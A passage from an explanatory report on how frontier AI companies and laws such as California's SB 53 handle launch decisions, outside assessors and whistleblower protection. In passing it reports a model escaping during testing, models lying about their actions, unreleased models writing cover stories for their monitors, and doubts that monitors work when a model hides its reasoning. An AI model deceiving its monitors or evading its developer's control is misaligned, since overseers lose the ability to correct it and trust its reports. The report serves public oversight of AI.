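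Before an outside release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts the model triggered during staff use. The most capable models also go to outside testers. Staff use therefore serves as a trial, as GPT-2's months with partner universities did, but with a model that can do far more damage.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Any employee can now also propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This helps an employee who has seen a safeguard fail, even if the failure caused no harm. It does less for someone who thinks a model isn't ready, because there may be no incident to disclose.

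The model that escaped in July did so during testing. If one escaped during training, a review between research and staff use would come too late. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".

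The documents fall short of a full safety case, which a reviewer can reject if one step of its argument lacks evidence. A list of safeguards shows only what the company has built. For example, a company can list "we monitor every model" as a safeguard, but a safety case would also need evidence that the monitors still work when a model hides its reasoning. The Axios sources doubted that the monitors would work then.

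### Outside assessors with limited access

The three fired employees had asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to place outside safety assessors inside the company, and they feared that it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and on November 16 its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would become embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

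It is less clear how much the assessors can learn. Chief executive Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that the program fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

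Employees often discuss a problem on Slack before anyone puts it in a report. An assessor who could see only formal test results in 2025 would probably have missed the warnings about ChatGPT's flattery, which staff reportedly discussed in a Slack channel.

The rules on conversations create another obstacle. Apollo Research said its assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried tester who isn't on the list therefore can't consult an assessor confidentially, and after the October firings some would probably rather say nothing.

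OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, or ask the company for a statement about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, said these evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

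That access could still be very useful. Assessors who can run an internal model can discover for themselves that it lies about its actions, but they need employees to tell them whether a manager ignored a warning or the company chose a launch date before the tests were finished. OpenAI has good reason to protect trade secrets and private messages, but it could let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence and still control what the assessor publishes.

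## December 2026: who can stop a launch and what protects staff who object

As of December 2026, Google has a forum that approves new models, while OpenAI's main review group can only advise its executives. California law protects employees from retaliation for reporting certain dangers, but it gives much more protection to those who report a possible catastrophe than to those who report that a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

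### Who decides at Google and OpenAI

The table draws mainly on Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties, and has a separate Preparedness Framework whose rules sometimes go further than the law.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a new model | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Safety Advisory Group |
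| Who decides | The same forum | OpenAI's leadership |
| Veto below the chief executive | Possibly the forum; the *Progress Report* doesn't disclose who can overrule it | None for the advisory group |
| What directors do | Some Alphabet directors sit on a council about long-term risks | The Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions |
| How staff can raise a concern | Not disclosed in the *Progress Report* | Anonymous hotline, incident reports, proposals to disclose an incident |
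| What the company publishes | Model cards and some risk reports | System cards, risk assessments and changes to the framework |

Google's arrangement is clearer than in 2024, when Google DeepMind's first safety framework didn't name anyone to decide on releases. The forum now approves models, and other reviewers check the products that use them. The product review would be more likely than the forum to stop a chatbot that gave bad medical advice, because Google's content rules cover medical information. But Google doesn't list the forum's members in its report. If most of them manage products, the forum resembles the company's old Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members also had to think about the business.

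Google's senior managers and some Alphabet directors also meet in an AGI Futures Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The council makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities, so it would be little help to a tester worried about next month's launch.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a launch, running more tests or adding protections, but leadership makes the final decision. Leadership's choice is limited by the company's framework, in which OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI also promises to write down why it accepts a risk and what conditions could make that reasoning fail. It never named such conditions when it released GPT-2 in stages. Written conditions would give a worried employee something definite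 to check, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to show the full justification to staff or the public.

These arrangements may soon change, since Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It's also unclear who now does the work under it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. This matters because the Safety Advisory Group can only consider tests that someone has run.

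### Boards and owners

A board can stop a launch only if its directors are willing to overrule the chief executive. Three of the four OpenAI directors who overruled their chief executive in 2023 soon left the board.

In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it restructure. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that sells ChatGPT. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticizes the company, its directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security, not stockholders' financial interests. The campaign also says the foundation's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

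*OpenAI Report Card*, also by critics, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who became the safety committee's chair in 2024, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding such a director. In a vote of all 11, those two would need four other directors for a majority. Their independence matters more if the committee can halt a release by itself than if it can only ask executives to reconsider.

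The rule about ignoring stockholders also has a weakness, because it depends on someone deciding which questions concern safety. If testers ask for three more weeks to study a strange result, an executive can call the request a scheduling matter, and the directors may then consider stockholders' interests. The agreement also moved OpenAI closer to a stock market listing, which would give more investors an interest in how such requests are classified.

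Directors have even less power if a founder runs the company and controls most shareholder votes, because the founder can replace them. At Meta, where founder Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, safety staff won a limit on companion chatbots only after enlisting more senior executives. Meta denies that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 policy gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust only an advisory role in changing the release rules. But the trust also received reports, from which people outside management would at least learn when the company had broken a rule.

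The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to make AI companies accept effective oversight. That same year, the California Assembly quoted the passage in its analysis of an AI bill. The state's governor signed a different AI bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI had also passed the revenue threshold. Developers have trained larger models since then, so the law probably covers more of them now.

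Any employee of these companies can report a breach of the law, including SB 53. A smaller group, called covered employees, can also report a danger that involves no breach of the law. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

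- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave a large gap. An attack on a hospital network may count if the model acts on its own, but LawAI points out that it doesn't count if a criminal orders the model to do it, however much damage it causes. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models in 2026 largely because they feared that people would use them for attacks.

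It's also unclear who is a covered employee. The term might include all information security staff, since the law counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press calls the definition "quite narrow". Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections fall short as written but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. Until a court settles the question, an employee who wrongly assumes they are covered may lose both their job and their legal claim.

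Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming. Outside evaluators have none either, and that would include the assessors OpenAI has embedded.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if people are in immediate danger. It also doesn't list outside assessors such as METR, so an employee like Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired in October, would need more than his conversations with METR to make a claim under this part of the law.

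The law bars developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports, according to the text on FindLaw. Non-disparagement agreements like OpenAI's old ones could therefore no longer stop those employees from going to the attorney general, though they might still stop them from talking to a newspaper.

### When a company breaks its own rules

The most useful part of California's SB 53 for staff who object to a launch may be its requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't, for up to $1 million per violation. An employee who believes the company skipped a promised test can therefore report a possible breach of the law, even if they aren't on the safety team. OpenAI's staff had no such law in 2024, when some of them thought the company had failed to follow its own process for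 testing GPT-4o.

This also rewards vague promises, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of three weeks of testing. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Some sources in Axios' November article said unreleased models were writing cover stories for the people monitoring them. If that happened outside such a test and raised the risk enough, the company would have to report it. Employees who reasonably believed the company had failed to do so could report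 the company.

Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is one of the few outside checks on models that a company never plans to release. But the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about safety incidents and employees' reports.

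### Reporting inside the company, and what retaliation costs

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. They must update the person who made the report every month and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Such a rule could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who learned about some safety matters by chance.

Anonymity offers little protection if only a few people knew the facts. If four people saw a test result, managers can narrow the source to those four, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to identify who reported it. An employee may use the channel in good faith, but can claim protection from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" the report, which is a stricter test.

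The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent because the employee can win damages and a court order, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October firings, the shifted burden could push the company to produce its evidence, if the employees had first made a protected report.

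A protected report to the state may also do little to stop a launch. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless a company has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its plans.

### Europe, New York and the federal bill

OpenAI's framework describes how the company meets the European Union's AI Act and the code of practice that goes with it. The company will consider at least every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models. It also promises to reassess a model if a serious incident or anything else undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for Europe. This gives a second board a formal role, though a parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors.

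The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. SB 53 doesn't include manipulation among its catastrophic risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. A worried tester may therefore have no failed test to cite before the launch.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects whistleblowers' family members, but SB 53 does not. LawAI considers this important in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI and one might keep quiet to protect the other's job.

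New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill would have protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed that part in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. However, New York already had a general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's.

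Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would let people who build and test AI take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and twice the lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements among the reasons for the bill and reports that 22 groups backed it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

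### Two employees with different fears

Suppose a tester at a large AI company in California finds that the company's chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose of a painkiller for a small child. A biologist on the company's safety team finds that an unreleased model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus. Both tell their managers, who decide to launch anyway.

| Law | The tester's report on medical advice | The biologist's report on the virus |
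|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report of a danger | Not protected | Protected, with reasonable cause |
| SB 53: report of a broken rule | Protected only if the company also broke SB 53 | Protected if the company seems to have broken its framework |
| California's general law | Protected if the company seems to be breaking another law | Same |
| New York's general law, for staff there | Probably protected | Probably protected |
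| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Federal bill | Not law when last checked, in June | Same |

Under SB 53 a covered employee could report a risk that a model would help someone kill 51 people with a virus, but the tester couldn't report a risk that its medical errors would kill 2,000. In the earlier invented example, dangerous medical answers killed that many people in a year, but in separate incidents. A wrong dose also isn't a weapon, a crime by an unsupervised model or an escape from control.

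The tester could look for another law the company is breaking. If the company advertises the chatbot as medically reliable while its own tests show otherwise, the tester might reasonably believe that the company is misleading consumers. California's general law would then protect a report to a government agency. But the report would have to be about the advertisement, even though the tester's real concern is the dose.

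According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law protects people, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. The tester wouldn't need to find a broken law, but would need evidence of a specific danger. Four bad answers out of 50 would be much better evidence than a feeling that the chatbot is unreliable.

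The biologist's position is stronger in California, but not secure. Suppose the biologist thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people, while a colleague puts the chance at 0.01%. The expected number of deaths is 100 by the biologist's estimate and 1 by the colleague's. The statute doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material", and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reports. If the biologist moved to the sales team, they would probably lose the protection for reporting the danger itself, even though they would know just as much about the virus.

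The tester may therefore have to rely on the company's own promises. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, and Google has rules on medical information. But neither gives the tester a right to sue if the company retaliates.

### Internal audit

None of these laws lets an employee or reviewer stop a launch. Companies could do more to make sure objections reach the people who decide, for example through internal audit. An audit team checks whether the company follows its own procedures. It reports directly to the board, so the executives whose work it examines can't edit its findings.

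The disputes over what Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had approved are a good argument for internal audit. An auditor could have compared the list of releases with the list of approvals, without relying on a leak or the chief executive's account.

An audit can find skipped reviews without examining every launch. If a company makes 40 launches a year and skips the review for four of them, an auditor who examines 10 launches at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one skipped review. With 20 launches, the chance is 95%.

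Most of this auditing can happen after a launch, so it needn't slow the company down, but it also can't stop the launch it examines. A false alarm usually means only that someone has to find a missing document. Secrecy is manageable because the auditors are employees. The more serious limitation is that an auditor can confirm that a review took place, such as Google's review of Bard, without knowing whether its conclusion was right.

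### Recorded dissent

A company could also require that a reviewer's written conclusion reach the decision-maker unchanged, and that the decision-maker answer it in writing. That would have settled much of the dispute over Bard. Jen Gennai could still have added her own view, but the senior leaders would have known that two reviewers wanted to block the launch. It might also have helped the testers who had doubts about ChatGPT's flattering update in 2025, because OpenAI's leaders would have seen those doubts in the testers' own words.

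Recording a dissent takes very little time, so companies are more likely to object that the record could become evidence against them. Emails from Meta's child safety staff became public through a lawsuit, and executives who remember that may prefer to hear objections by phone. But the public learned of the staff's objections from those emails, and a company that answers objections well could use the record to defend itself.

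False alarms are a more serious problem, but staff objections can be worth acting on even when most are wrong. Suppose five of a company's 100 launches are dangerous, and its reviewers object to four of those and to 19 of the 95 safe ones. Only about one objection in six is right. If each objection leads to two weeks of extra tests costing $1 million, the company spends $23 million. If those tests catch half of the four dangers, and each would have done $50 million of damage, they prevent $100 million of damage, so the company should act on the objections. But executives who have seen 19 mistaken warnings may stop taking the others seriously.

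### Independent review

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for their careers, although they may depend on it for access or fees. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The California Assembly explained that the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState reports that neither California's nor New York's final law included the audits, although California's AI policy working group had recommended them.

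The auditors would also need standards for judging a company. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management and that researchers lack a stable consensus on many questions. An auditor could confirm that a company had stayed within its own limit, but might have no accepted basis for judging whether the limit was safe.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released two flagship models between September and December 2026. Outsiders who want to influence a launch need access to each model beforehand. Google showed that this is possible by giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtaining assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. But Google could choose its evaluators and decide what to do with their findings. OpenAI's framework likewise says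 only that it "may" ask outside experts for input.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for outside review of AI systems than for internal audit, because every additional person with access could leak a trade secret or a dangerous technique. A company can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on its own systems and by checking their reports for sensitive details before publication. The company shouldn't be able to remove their conclusions, or the public would learn no more from outside reviewers than it did from Bard's internal ones.

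### A temporary hold

A company could go further and let its reviewers delay a launch for a fixed time. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could hold a model for two weeks, or longer if the board's safety committee extended the hold. The reviewers would get time to finish a test, and the directors would have to hear about the dispute.

False alarms would do more harm than under recorded dissent, because every hold would delay a product. The company could limit reviewers to four holds a year, so they would have to save them for their most serious concerns. It would then have to accept that a fifth dangerous product might launch, or let the committee grant an extra hold.

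In 2023 OpenAI said its advisory group had no power to "filibuster". A fixed two-week hold is much weaker than a filibuster. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 each lasted about that long, and despite those pauses the company had a new flagship model on sale by December.
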